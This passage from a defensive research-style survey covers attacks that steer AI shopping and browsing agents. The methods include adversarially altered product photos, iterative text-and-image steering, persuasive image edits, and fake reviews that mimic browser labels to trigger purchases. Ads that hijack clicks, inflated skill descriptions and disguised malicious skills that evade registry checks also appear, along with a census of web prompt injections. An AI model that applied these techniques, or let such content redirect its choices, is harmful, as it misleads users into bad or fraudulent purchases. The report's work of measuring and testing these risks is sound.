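| Gradual pixel changes using the model's weights | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| The same from a random start | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Changes tuned on four CLIP models | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports attack success rates of 66.9% on LLaVA and 15.5% on Qwen for the CLIP attack. These rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents would have made anyway. By the same calculation, LLaVA would have a success rate of 9.8% with no attack. The attack lowered correct purchases by 57.1 percentage points on LLaVA and 13.8 on Qwen.

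LLaVA-1.5 uses one of the four CLIP models as its vision encoder, so the attacker had the weights of the part that mattered most. This helps explain why an attack without the full model's weights did more damage than the two that used them. Qwen2.5-VL has a different encoder, which probably accounts for some of its resistance.

### A $50 watch that passed for a Rolex

The most direct evidence about commercial models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They used a method known for about a decade, which adjusts the pixels of one picture until public CLIP models give it an embedding similar to that of another picture or a phrase.

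In one test, the six models compared photographs of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the photo of the $50 watch to match the embedding of a $10,000 Rolex Submariner, all six recommended the $50 watch. Their advice would have been reasonable if that watch had been a Rolex. The researchers call this "AI authority laundering", because the user takes the attacker's falsehood for the honest opinion of a trusted assistant.

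The attack also worked on a commercial browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for smart watches and replaced one product photo with a picture of a candy watch, altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium".

Sellers might also use the method against a rival. With the original photos, all six models preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung watch. The researchers then changed each colour value in the Apple Watch photo by at most 4 steps to make it resemble a toy candy watch, and most of the models switched to the Samsung. A content-only attacker can't edit a competitor's photo but could upload an altered one when reselling the competitor's product.

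Zhang and colleagues chose the product pictures by hand and presented them as individual demonstrations, so the results don't show how often the attack would succeed in a shop. They did measure success rates for altered photos of celebrities. Four models recognised the person the attacker intended in 22–54% of cases but failed to recognise the real person in 84–96%. If the same holds for products, hiding what an item is would be much easier than passing it off as a particular luxury brand.

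The attack is harder when a picture contains text, because the models read text well. For boxes of medicine, the researchers had to allow changes of up to 32 steps, which people are more likely to notice. A model's answer can also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes whose image had been altered to resemble Nike Air Jordans, but it mentioned their "Air Jordan styling", which might puzzle a user looking at unbranded shoes.

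An image search may also fail to reveal that a photo was altered. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photo of Donald Trump. An agent that used such a search to check a photo could find support for its mistake.

### Changing the picture and the text together

A real seller would probably change both the photo and the description. Jiang and colleagues tested this combination with a method they call Cross-Modal Preference Steering. They gave the agent a page of eight films or products and a general request that several of them met, such as one for a romantic film or a Bluetooth speaker.

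GPT-4.1 repeatedly made small edits to the target's description and checked which item the agent chose, under rules that forbade false information. The method also changed the picture's pixels by at most 8 steps, tuning the changes on a pool of 19 CLIP models. GPT-4.1 chose the idea that the picture should convey to support the text. The attacker could see the user's request and the agent's choice, but not the model's weights.

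The table gives the share of 100 rounds in which the agent chose the target. The target was a random item, so the chance rate of 12.5% is a fair baseline on average. For comparison, the researchers tested an older image attack and an attack that adds superlatives to an item's name or description.

| Model and task | Older image attack | Superlatives in name | Superlatives in description | New method, text only | New method, text and image |
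|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, films | 18% | 42% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, films | 16% | 31% | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, films | 13% | 20% | 23% | 26% | 32% |
| Pixtral-Large, films | 10% | 8% | 19% | 38% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 19% | 48% | 70% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, shopping | 20% | 41% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, shopping | 11% | 22% | 28% | 33% | 41% |
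| Pixtral-Large, shopping | 14% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the effect came from the text, although Jiang and colleagues emphasise the combination of text and image. On GPT-4.1, adding the altered picture to the text raised the shopping result from 67% to 71%. With 100 rounds in each condition, the margin of error on this difference is about 13 points, so the picture may have added nothing. Across all eight rows, it added 3.5 points on average, with a margin of error of about 4.6. The combination never did worse than text alone, which suggests a small real effect, most likely on Qwen.

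Crude superlatives in the description also worked about as well as the new method on GPT-4.1 in the shopping task, at 70%. The new method's advantage there was that its changes were harder to detect, which matters for the protections discussed later.

These gains from text are far larger than the average gain of 3–6 points from honest titles in the ACES shop. An ACES seller had one attempt, whereas this attacker kept revising the text while watching the agent's choices. The vague requests may also have helped the attacker.

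In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues changed only the picture, adding a quality that shoppers often search for, such as a material or a brand. The target's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8% on GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% on Qwen-2.5-VL. The increase on GPT-4.1 was only 7 percentage points, although similar changes had made it misdescribe photographs in 62.5% of cases. It seems easier to make a model mistake one object for another than to change which of eight items it chooses. The watch test avoided this difficulty by offering only two items and making one look like a much more expensive item.

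### Warm light, plants and better furniture

A hotel owner with no technical knowledge can ask an image editor to make a room look more appealing. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the MIT Media Lab, tested how such edits affect a model's choices. It used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: choosing products, houses, job candidates and hotels.

The researchers first told Google's image editor to make each picture more attractive while keeping the subject the same. They then used three automated methods to look for better edits. In the method that won most often, a panel of judges, all running Gemini 3 Flash, votes between two versions of a picture. The judges explain their votes, another model uses the explanations to revise the loser's editing instructions, and the process repeats until neither version has a clear advantage.

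Nine vision-language models then chose between pairs of pictures, with each pair shown in both orders to limit position bias. Equally attractive versions would each have won half the time. One simple edit raised a picture's chance of winning by about 20–40 percentage points over the original, and the two better search methods often added another 10–30 points. The models came from several companies and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so edits that worked on one company's model usually worked on the others too.

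The same edits also worked on people. In a study with 154 participants, the originals won about 30% of their contests and the final versions won 62–68%. The simple edits raised the win rate by 26–32 percentage points over the originals. This is within the range for the models, which suggests that the edits influenced people and models about equally.

The hotel edits included warmer light, plants, people in the room, and better furniture and fabrics. Warm light may be fair presentation, but adding a new sofa that the hotel doesn't have misrepresents the room. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits add minor amenities that could rationally make a picture more attractive. Their results therefore combine the effects of presentation with those of apparent improvements to the room. The effect of lighting alone could be considerably smaller than the combined effect.

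Later sellers may also not need to run the full search. The researchers summarised the successful edits as short instructions and gave these to the image editor. For hotels and houses, a single edit made this way brought the results closer to those of the full search. If hotel owners share such instructions, anyone can follow them.

### What the attacker needs, and which results reach commercial models

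| Study | What the attacker needs | Where choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | The rival pictures and many answers from the model | Three open models; no gain in a later test on four newer open models |
| Seip and Hein | The weights of the model or of the open model it comes from | Four open models and several descendants; almost no change on two small commercial models |
| Paredes La Torre | The model's weights or public CLIP models | Two open models, one of them only slightly |
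| Qian and Kang | The weights of other open models and the page layout | Two open-model agents and three older commercial models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Public CLIP models, the user's request and the agent's choices | GPT-4.1 and other models, mainly through text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public CLIP models and a well-chosen picture to imitate | Six widely used models and ChatGPT Atlas, in individual demonstrations |
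| Cherep and colleagues | An image editor, with a judge model for the best results | Nine models on average, seven of them commercial |

The owner of the Lyon hotel can download CLIP, use an image editor and test the results on a personal account with the agent. The watch demonstrations and the MIT study are the most relevant to this attacker, and both cover commercial models. However, the demonstrations don't include a success rate for products, and the MIT study showed models only pictures, without prices or reviews.

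Two of the results on commercial models seem to conflict. Seip and Hein's photos had almost no effect on GPT-5.4-nano, while Zhang and colleagues' photos changed the advice of the larger GPT 5.4, perhaps because the attacks had different aims. Seip and Hein tuned their photos to affect the attention inside particular open models, and other models may distribute their attention differently. Zhang and colleagues tuned theirs to change what the picture appears to show, which similar encoders are likely to represent in similar ways. The size of the model and the design of the page may also have mattered.

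None of these studies tested altered photos on a full booking page with a commercial agent from late 2026. To estimate its own risk, a company could test its agent on four versions of the same Lyon listing: one with the original photo, one with a better photo of the real room as a harmless control, one with a photo edited to add furniture the room lacks, and one with small pixel changes to the photo. The company should first put all four photos through the site's usual resizing and compression, because Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression and blurring considerably weakened their attack. They also found that tuning the photo to account for compression restored much of the attack's effect.

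The tester should shuffle any letter labels as well as the listings' positions. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, found that models choosing products from pictures of shelves favoured certain positions and the letter A. If the edited photo were always labelled A, the tester could mistake a bias towards that letter for an effect of the new sofa.

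## Testing which links, shops and tools an agent chooses

A better photo or a false review can lead an agent to choose one listing over others on the same page. An agent that completes a purchase also chooses which links to follow, which shop to use and sometimes which extra software to load, and each choice changes what it reads next. In a ranking test, all the options stay in view, so the agent can still notice that another one suits the user better, but after a click it sees only the page it has reached.

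### From a product page to a payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular coffee grinder for under €120. The agent opens the grinder's page in a large online shop, where it costs €115. The page also has customer reviews and an advertisement for the same grinder at €79 on another site.

The shop's own button takes the agent to the shop's checkout, but the advertisement takes it to a site where one person may have written the price, the reviews and the returns policy. The advertiser was a content-only attacker who controlled a single rectangle on the first page, but after one click controls everything the agent reads. The agent fills in the address and asks the user to approve a payment of €79 for the right grinder, and the user has little reason to refuse.

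The agent may still notice something odd and go back, so

P(bad payment) = P(wrong click) × P(the agent never turns back)

Suppose an agent clicks a fake shop's advertisement in 10% of runs and then has to pass through three more pages before it pays. If it has a 30% chance of turning back on each page, it reaches payment with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, so 3.4% of all runs end in a payment to the fake shop. If the shop is more convincing and the chance of turning back is only 5% a page, 8.6% of all runs end that way. A test that stopped at the first click would score both shops at 10%.

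The damage can also spread beyond the agent that clicked. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey of attacks on web agents, notes that other agents may rely on the first agent's summary of a malicious page or on data it took from there. Those agents never see the page, so they have even less chance of noticing the problem.

Agents also fail at long tasks when there is no attacker. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that when Visa tested shopping agents on tasks such as buying a television, they failed nearly half the time. As in ranking tests, the tester therefore needs runs on the untampered site for comparison. It also helps to record every page the agent visited, the first click that departed from the request, and whether the agent later turned back.

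The choice of model also matters. For *Can AI shopping agents be trusted*, the security company F-Secure tested Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on a mock marketplace with a payment page. F-Secure assumed that future shopping agents won't run on the newest and most expensive models. That seems sensible, since a test of the strongest model may reveal little about the agent that most people end up using.

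### One review and an unintended order

In the grinder example, the agent was already trying to buy something. Choi, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University (2026) made agents click a purchase button when the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. Their attack, described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, needed one fake review, which anyone with an ordinary account could post.

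The attack exploits the way many browser agents click. A program turns the web page into a simplified list of its text, links and buttons, including the text of reviews, and gives each element a label. The language model reads the list and outputs a label, and the program clicks the matching element on the real page. The fake review imitated the list entry for a harmless button that would show more reviews, but used the label of the shop's "Buy Now" button. When the model selected that label to see more reviews, the program clicked "Buy Now".

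The model mistook a customer's words for information from its own browser. The review gave the agent no instructions and made no false claim about a product. The model was still trying to summarise the reviews throughout the attack, so a check on whether its intentions matched the user's request would probably have found nothing wrong.

The attack worked on three agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser, and Google's Antigravity, a coding tool that can also browse. Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation first, but told them only that it wanted to click an element, not which one or why. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that on Claude in Chrome the request for a summary ended with a one-click order, and that the attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8. These demonstrations show that such an order is possible, but not how often it would happen. A single click can spend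 money only where the shop already has the user's card and address. Elsewhere it would open a checkout page, and the agent would have another chance to stop.

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it gives elements random labels that the writer of a review can't predict. Choi and colleagues tested this protection separately by asking six models questions about simplified web pages. The table shows how often a model returned the attacker's false information.

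| Model | Predictable labels | Random labels, attacker doesn't know them | Random labels, attacker guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0% | 60% |

All these rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attacks per model, so the differences between models are uncertain. The effect of random labels is much clearer, but it depends entirely on keeping the labels secret. Four of the models did worse when the attacker guessed a random label than when the labels were predictable, perhaps because an unusual label looked like proof that the entry was genuine.

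Resistance to injected commands gave almost no protection against this kind of false data. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, 0.2% of 935 injected commands succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 without added defences, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that used such data. A company that tests its agent only with hidden commands could therefore conclude that the agent is nearly immune, even though false data still works about half the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems the team reported to them.

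### Advertisements that look like part of the page

Some agents work from a screenshot instead of a list of the page's elements. They decide what to click, then work out where it is on the screen, a step called visual grounding. *Magnetic Ads*, a course project by Navot at the University of Washington, tested whether an advertisement could draw the agent's click. The attacker controlled only the advertisement.

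In the simpler version, the advertisement contained something that resembled the button the agent was looking for, an old trick used against people. Navot asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model from the research institute Ai2, where to click to get a deal. For each model, Navot needed fewer than five queries to find an advertisement that fooled it in three out of three trials. Three successes in three trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and Navot had adjusted the advertisements until they worked. The result is therefore better evidence that such advertisements are easy to make than that they always succeed. Navot thought they were unlikely to fool a person, and a site that reviews its advertising could reject them.

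The second version would be harder to reject. Navot made small changes to the pixels of a real advertisement, which led a model to report a search bar and purchase buttons that weren't there. At the best balance between strength and visibility, each colour value changed by at most about 13 steps out of 255, which was hard to see on a textured picture. Navot found that the same altered advertisement also worked on other pages and in other positions.

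But the model in this test was YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector that Navot had trained on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites. It detected buttons but didn't carry out any tasks. The attack also required access to the model's weights, and it stopped working when the screen resolution changed. Navot expected the method to carry over to larger models but didn't test this. The tests of altered photographs described earlier give reason to doubt that it would, since pictures that Seip and Hein tuned on open models had almost no effect on two small commercial ones.

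Advertisements should be tested separately because they can take the agent to another site. A manipulated hotel photo, by contrast, usually leads to a booking on the same platform, which can cancel it or refund the user. The control should be an ordinary advertisement of the same size in the same place, since an agent may sometimes click on advertisements by mistake. The tester should also vary the screen size, because an attack that works at only one resolution would reach only some users.

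Real buttons can influence an agent too. For a thesis at Brown University, Shulman ran four controlled shopping experiments with Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. "Buy Now" buttons and signs of popularity significantly affected its choices, while warnings of scarcity mostly did not. Signs of popularity could make it choose the more expensive of two products with the same rating. The weak effect of scarcity agrees with the results from the ACES shop. A site could therefore steer an agent with features that many shops already use, without causing its model to misjudge where anything is on the page.

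### An obviously fake deal

An agent that reaches a suspicious offer can still refuse to buy. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), from the No Hacks column in *Search Engine Journal*, reports a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping over 6,156 runs. The models bought a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus always avoided it.

The 37% average includes Claude Opus, which never bought the fake deal in 684 runs. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average (37% × 9/8), though some could have bought it far more often and others hardly at all. Claude Opus's true rate on the same test is very likely below about 0.5%, so luck is a poor explanation for its result.

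The 37% is harder to interpret as a measure of manipulation. The chance rate would be 33% among three offers but only 10% among ten. A very low price is also a good reason to choose an offer if the agent doesn't check whether the offer is real. A tester would measure the effect of the signs of fraud by comparing how often the model buys the fake deal and a genuine one at the same price. If it buys both equally often, the signs are not affecting its choice. If it buys neither, it may be rejecting any very low price, and the user would miss real bargains.

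Claude Opus's result also does not show that it is safe from other kinds of manipulation. When Luo and Chen altered three search results, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended an invented brand nearly half the time. The altered pages looked ordinary, whereas Manic's deal was meant to look fake. The fake shops in CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* are probably more like the altered pages, since scammers want their shops to look real.

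Results for one model also may not hold for others from the same company. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, had three Claude models make 1,980 picks from the same 20 products, and the models never agreed on the top product. A shop or agent company that tests one Claude model and then switches to a cheaper one needs to repeat the test.

### Choosing between tools

An agent may have to choose a tool before it opens any shop. One kind of tool is an agent skill, a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. Anyone can publish a skill in an online registry. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and reads the full instructions later, so it chooses a skill by its description, much as it would choose a hotel by its listing. Whoever wrote the description also wrote the instructions that the agent will follow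 if it chooses the skill.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested how easily a description can affect which skill an agent chooses. They collected 100 real skills from ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw: 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompt writing. They then made copies of each skill, adding one sentence to the description and changing nothing else. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, said it was actively maintained, or called it trustworthy and secure.

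An agent received a realistic request and had to choose between the original skill and one of its copies. Each model completed 2,000 trials, covering 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five requests per skill. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-235B. Since both skills did the same thing, an agent without a preference would choose the copy half the time, but the agents chose it 77.6% of the time on average. The rate was above 50% for all four models and all four kinds of sentence, and Gemma and Qwen each chose the copy in more than 80% of trials. Exaggeration and urging had the strongest effects.

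A preference of 77.6% means the sentence multiplied the copy's odds of being chosen by about 3.5. If the effect were the same in a list of ten equal skills, the altered skill's share would rise from 10% to about 28% under the conditional logit formula. The figure would probably differ in a real registry, because its skills are not identical and several developers might add such a sentence.

The experiment also lacked a harmless control, such as a neutral sentence of similar length, so part of the effect could come from the copy's longer description. The wording seems to matter, because results differed between the four kinds of sentence, but how well a neutral one would do is unknown.

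If an agent picks a copied skill over the identical original, the user loses nothing, although the honest developer loses a user. The user can be harmed when someone copies a useful skill, adds a persuasive sentence and changes the instructions. In the Lyon booking, an altered travel skill could limit the agent's search to one booking site. The agent might then do every later step correctly, including comparing hotels fairly and confirming the payment, but the best hotel would never appear in the results. The user would see a reasonable booking and probably wouldn't know that the agent had chosen a skill.

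Skills can do more harm than narrowing a search. Saha and colleagues note that criminals have already used OpenClaw skills to spread software that steals data from Mac computers. To test whether a registry would stop such skills, they built a local copy of ClawHub's checks and submitted 94 skills that each contained a plainly written malicious instruction. The checks rated none of them clean, but rated about 32% only suspicious, and ClawHub's policy would leave these available with a warning. When the researchers disguised the instruction in four ways, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills escaped a block. The most successful disguise worked because a reviewing model read only part of each long file, which a registry could fix by checking the whole file.

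An altered skill also has to appear in the agent's search results. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to each skill's file, roughly 1% of the average file's length, to make it match a search term more closely. When they ranked each altered skill against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top three 56% of the time. A typical unaltered skill in a group of 20 would rank that high about 15% of the time.

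Established skills had some protection when the ranking also counted downloads. Under that ranking, altered skills with no downloads beat newly published ones in 94% of comparisons at launch but in only 40% an hour later, presumably because the other skills had gained downloads by then. An attacker could try to buy or fake downloads.

The researchers tested the search, the selection and the registry's checks separately. The three success rates can't be multiplied to get the overall risk, because a sentence that helps a skill get selected might also make a reviewer suspicious. A registry could measure that risk by running the same altered skills through all three stages in a closed copy of its system, then letting an agent finish the user's task with whichever skill it chose.

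## Working out who is harmed and by how much

Manipulated content causes harm when a real user's agent reads it and the user, or an honest seller, loses something as a result. A high success rate in a laboratory does not by itself show that this has happened. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory than from experiments, and much of it concerns something slightly different from manipulated content.

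### Hidden commands on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran one of the first large-scale searches for prompt injections on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found further pages through two search engines for internet-connected servers. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, then removed tutorials and news articles that merely discussed such commands. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from the Common Crawl addresses, or about one in every 124,000 addresses searched.

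Roughly a tenth of the injections, 1,521 on 1,257 pages, tried to improve someone's reputation, while the largest group told the model to produce garbage. Among the reputation injections, 1,040 promoted content or a product, 542 demanded that the model cite a source, and 502 demanded a positive review (some did more than one). Page counts exaggerate the number of people involved, since a single site repeated one demand for citations on 540 pages. The reputation injections came from 139 hosts, which is probably a better guide to how many parties were trying this.

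Few of the injections in the archive came from content-only attackers writing reviews. Site operators wrote 81% of them, and comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these commands. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when given it in a form that preserved more of its structure. Small models obeyed most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. The researchers did not test recommendations or purchases.

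Judging by these numbers, hidden commands currently seem to do little damage to shoppers. However, agents do not read pages at random, and shopping sites had higher rates of injection than banking or air travel sites. More seriously, the search looked only for commands. It would have missed a false review about a dangerous taxi driver, because a planted claim contains no telltale phrase. Nobody has a comparable count of planted claims, even though they worked better than commands in several of the tests described earlier.

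Some established companies have tried a related method. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a lasting preference in the assistant's memory. The companies typically hid them behind a button offering to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. The success of the prompts varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft did not measure how many users clicked or bought anything as a result.

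### Fake shops and ordinary mistakes

Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and shopping agents often can't distinguish them from the originals, according to CBS News. *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites that copied 60 brands. These shops are fraudulent, but their owners may not have done anything to influence an AI agent. CBS News describes the agents as "accidentally" steering people to them.

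A British case raises the same doubt. *'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, from the UK consumer-protection body National Trading Standards, describes clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that took payment for goods that never arrived. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found AI systems recommending such clones, sending them hundreds of visitors a day. National Trading Standards attributes this to criminals "poisoning" the models with malicious documents in their training data. The research it cites shows that such poisoning is possible, but not that the owners of these clones did it. A search tool might simply have found a page that looked like the real shop.

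The fullest figures come from Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits and so has an interest in the problem. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers, according to SecurityLab's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026). About 9% of the answers contained a risky site (15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini). Of those answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, which is about 5% of all answers (9% × 57%). Only 9% of the answers with a risky site warned against it.

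Some of these errors happened without an attacker. The systems sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none, and Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a scammer could buy them later. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. Podqi used prepared questions and has no data on how many people clicked or lost money.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower rate from a narrower test, with malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers about the login pages of large banks and retailers. The difference is unsurprising, because Podqi also counted sites that were merely suspicious, and found risky links about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

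Whether a scammer targeted the agent matters a good deal when estimating harm, even though it hardly matters to the person who paid. If an agent sends 2% of buyers to fake shops without manipulation and 3% with it, manipulation is responsible for one percentage point, and a defence that stopped all manipulated content would leave two thirds of those cases.

### An estimate for 1,000 purchases

The harm to users from one kind of manipulation is roughly

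H = N × E × Δs × L

- **N** is the number of purchases.
- **E** is exposure, the share of purchases in which the agent reads the manipulated content before choosing.
- **Δs** is the change in selection, meaning how much more often the agent picks the target after reading the content than it would otherwise.
- **L** is the average loss when the choice changes: the value to the user of the option they would have got, minus the value of the one they got, with the price taken into account.

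For the Lyon booking, L is zero if the planted claim moves the user between two equally good hotels at the same price. If the user would have paid €40 more for a quiet room but gets a noisy one above the tram line at the same price, L is €40.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 purchases of $200 each, a price close to Forter's average agent order. All the inputs are assumptions. For Δs, the tests with fake travel reviews found increases of about 6 points for plain praise and 60 points for false claims of a hazard at rival firms. A plausible middle value is therefore 30 points for content that the agent has read.

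| Case | Exposure | Change in selection | Changed choices | Loss per changed choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 10 points | 0.5 | $10 | $5 |
| Middle | 5% | 30 points | 15 | $30 | $450 |
| High | 20% | 50 points | 100 | $60 | $6,000 |
| Fake shop, nothing delivered | 1% | 30 points | 3 | $200 | $600 |

The middle case averages 45 cents per purchase, but the whole loss falls on 15 of 1,000 people, who lose $30 each on average. The fake shop affects far fewer people but costs more in total unless the card company refunds the victims, so it makes sense to estimate outright fraud separately.

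The high estimate is 1,200 times the low one, and most of that gap comes from exposure, which accounts for a factor of 40. More laboratory tests of persuasion would not narrow the range much. A company that runs an agent could instead take a random sample of real sessions and check what share of the pages its agent read contained false claims about the options. This would be tedious, but outsiders can't do it for the company.

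Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the 1,000 purchases involve big brands, with 1% exposure and a 10-point effect, and half involve small local firms, with 9% exposure and a 50-point effect. The averages are 5% and 30 points, as in the middle case, and multiplying them gives 15 changed choices. Calculating each half separately and adding the results gives 23 (0.5 + 22.5). Since small firms seem to have both higher exposure and larger effects, a tester should calculate the number of changed choices separately for each category.

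The estimate also depends on what N counts. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, while agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150. If N counts only orders placed by agents, it leaves out most of the people who took an AI system's advice. But those people looked at the shop themselves before paying, so Δs should be smaller for them.

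A wrong choice can cost the user a cent or the whole price, so counting wrong choices is not enough to measure harm. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies AI buyers in an artificial market with two sellers, who can present economically equivalent fees in different ways. It tracks the sellers' earnings and consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus what they pay.

### How much more a seller could charge

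A seller whose manipulation works can use it to sell more at the same price or to sell the same amount at a higher price. The ACES coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 give a rough idea of the second. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge added 1.060 to a product's utility, and the logarithm of the price had a weight of −1.623. If a seller gains the badge and raises the price from p to p′, the agent is as likely as before to choose the product when

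1.060 − 1.623 × ln(p′/p) = 0

p′/p = exp(1.060/1.623) = exp(0.653) ≈ 1.92

So the seller could charge 92% more and keep the same chance of selection. On a $200 purchase, the endorsement would account for about $96 of the price, more than three times the $30 loss in the middle case.

To see why the seller might prefer this, take a product that costs €80 to supply, sells at €100 and wins 10% of requests. Out of 100 requests, the seller makes 10 sales and a profit of €200. If the seller adds a false badge and keeps the same price, the share rises to 24.3% and the profit to €486. If the seller adds the badge and charges €192, sales return to 10 but the profit rises to €1,120.

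The 92% is best treated as an upper limit. The same formula implies that an honest seller with no badge could also charge €192, make 3.7 sales and earn about €415, twice the original profit. If that were true of real shops, prices would already be much higher. The ACES researchers raised few prices that far, so the formula is least reliable at such prices. The badge in their shop also came from the platform, and a seller's own false claim may influence agents less.

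The result also depends heavily on the request being vague. ACES found that price carries more weight when the user is price-sensitive, which alone would cut the possible increase to between 12% and 24%. The badge also had little effect for these users. A user can therefore remove much of this risk by mentioning that price matters.

Expressing cues as prices puts badges, positions and false claims on one scale that a manager or regulator can understand. Buecheler and colleagues used such price equivalents to audit sellers' cues across seven models, according to *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*.

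### Prices can change even when nobody cheats

The calculation above holds every other seller's price fixed. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, built a model in which prices respond. Three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality, and a platform hosts two of them. Without AI, shoppers see only those two and give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. An AI assistant finds all three products and shows each shopper the two that suit them best, while an AI agent picks the best one for the shopper. Both know exactly what the shopper wants, and nobody manipulates either AI.

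Some shoppers still end up worse off with the assistant than without it. In an invented example, a shopper values the high-quality product at €100, the middle one at €80 and the low one at €40. Without the assistant, she sees the high one at €60 and the low one at €30. The high one offers two and a half times the quality for twice the price, so quality stands out and she buys it, gaining €40. With the assistant, she sees the high one at €55 and the middle one at €42. The high one costs 31% more but is only 25% better, so price stands out. If this makes her count quality at 60% of its worth to her, the middle product looks slightly better (€48 − €42 against €60 − €55). She buys it and gains €38, which is €2 less than without the assistant, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and her original choice became cheaper.

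An agent that chooses for a shopper avoids the mistake of undervaluing quality, but it doesn't always lower prices. Shoppers who make this mistake hold down the price of good products, so the price can rise when an agent values quality fully. In other cases in the model, both shoppers and the platform gain from AI. These results are theoretical and depend on shoppers misjudging quality in one particular way. They still complicate the harm estimate, because a fall in the number of wrong choices doesn't guarantee that users are better off, and a change in users' losses after a company introduces an agent may have nothing to do with manipulation.

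### Users

Financial losses are the easiest to count. Harm to people's safety is harder to measure because the worst outcomes are rare and an average hides them. In the deep-research tests, one system named an invented supplement in 10% of its reports on real medical questions. Putting a dollar value on that would require knowing what the supplement contained and who took it. It would be more honest to report the number of unsafe recommendations per 1,000 requests alongside the financial estimate, as a separate figure.

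Users can also lose control of a choice without losing money or being put at risk. Someone who asks an agent for a quiet hotel wants it to search on their terms. If an invented vote decides the result, the hotel owner has made the choice, even if the room is quiet. Some people won't care when the result is good. The loss of control is harder to dismiss when the user would have objected to the reason, for instance if they try to avoid a certain company and a stored note favours it without their knowledge.

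Planted memories need a different calculation, because one click can affect many later requests. If a false note stays in memory for 50 relevant recommendations and changes 2% of them, each click changes one choice on average. The formula above divides by purchases, which would make the same event look trivial.

### Honest sellers

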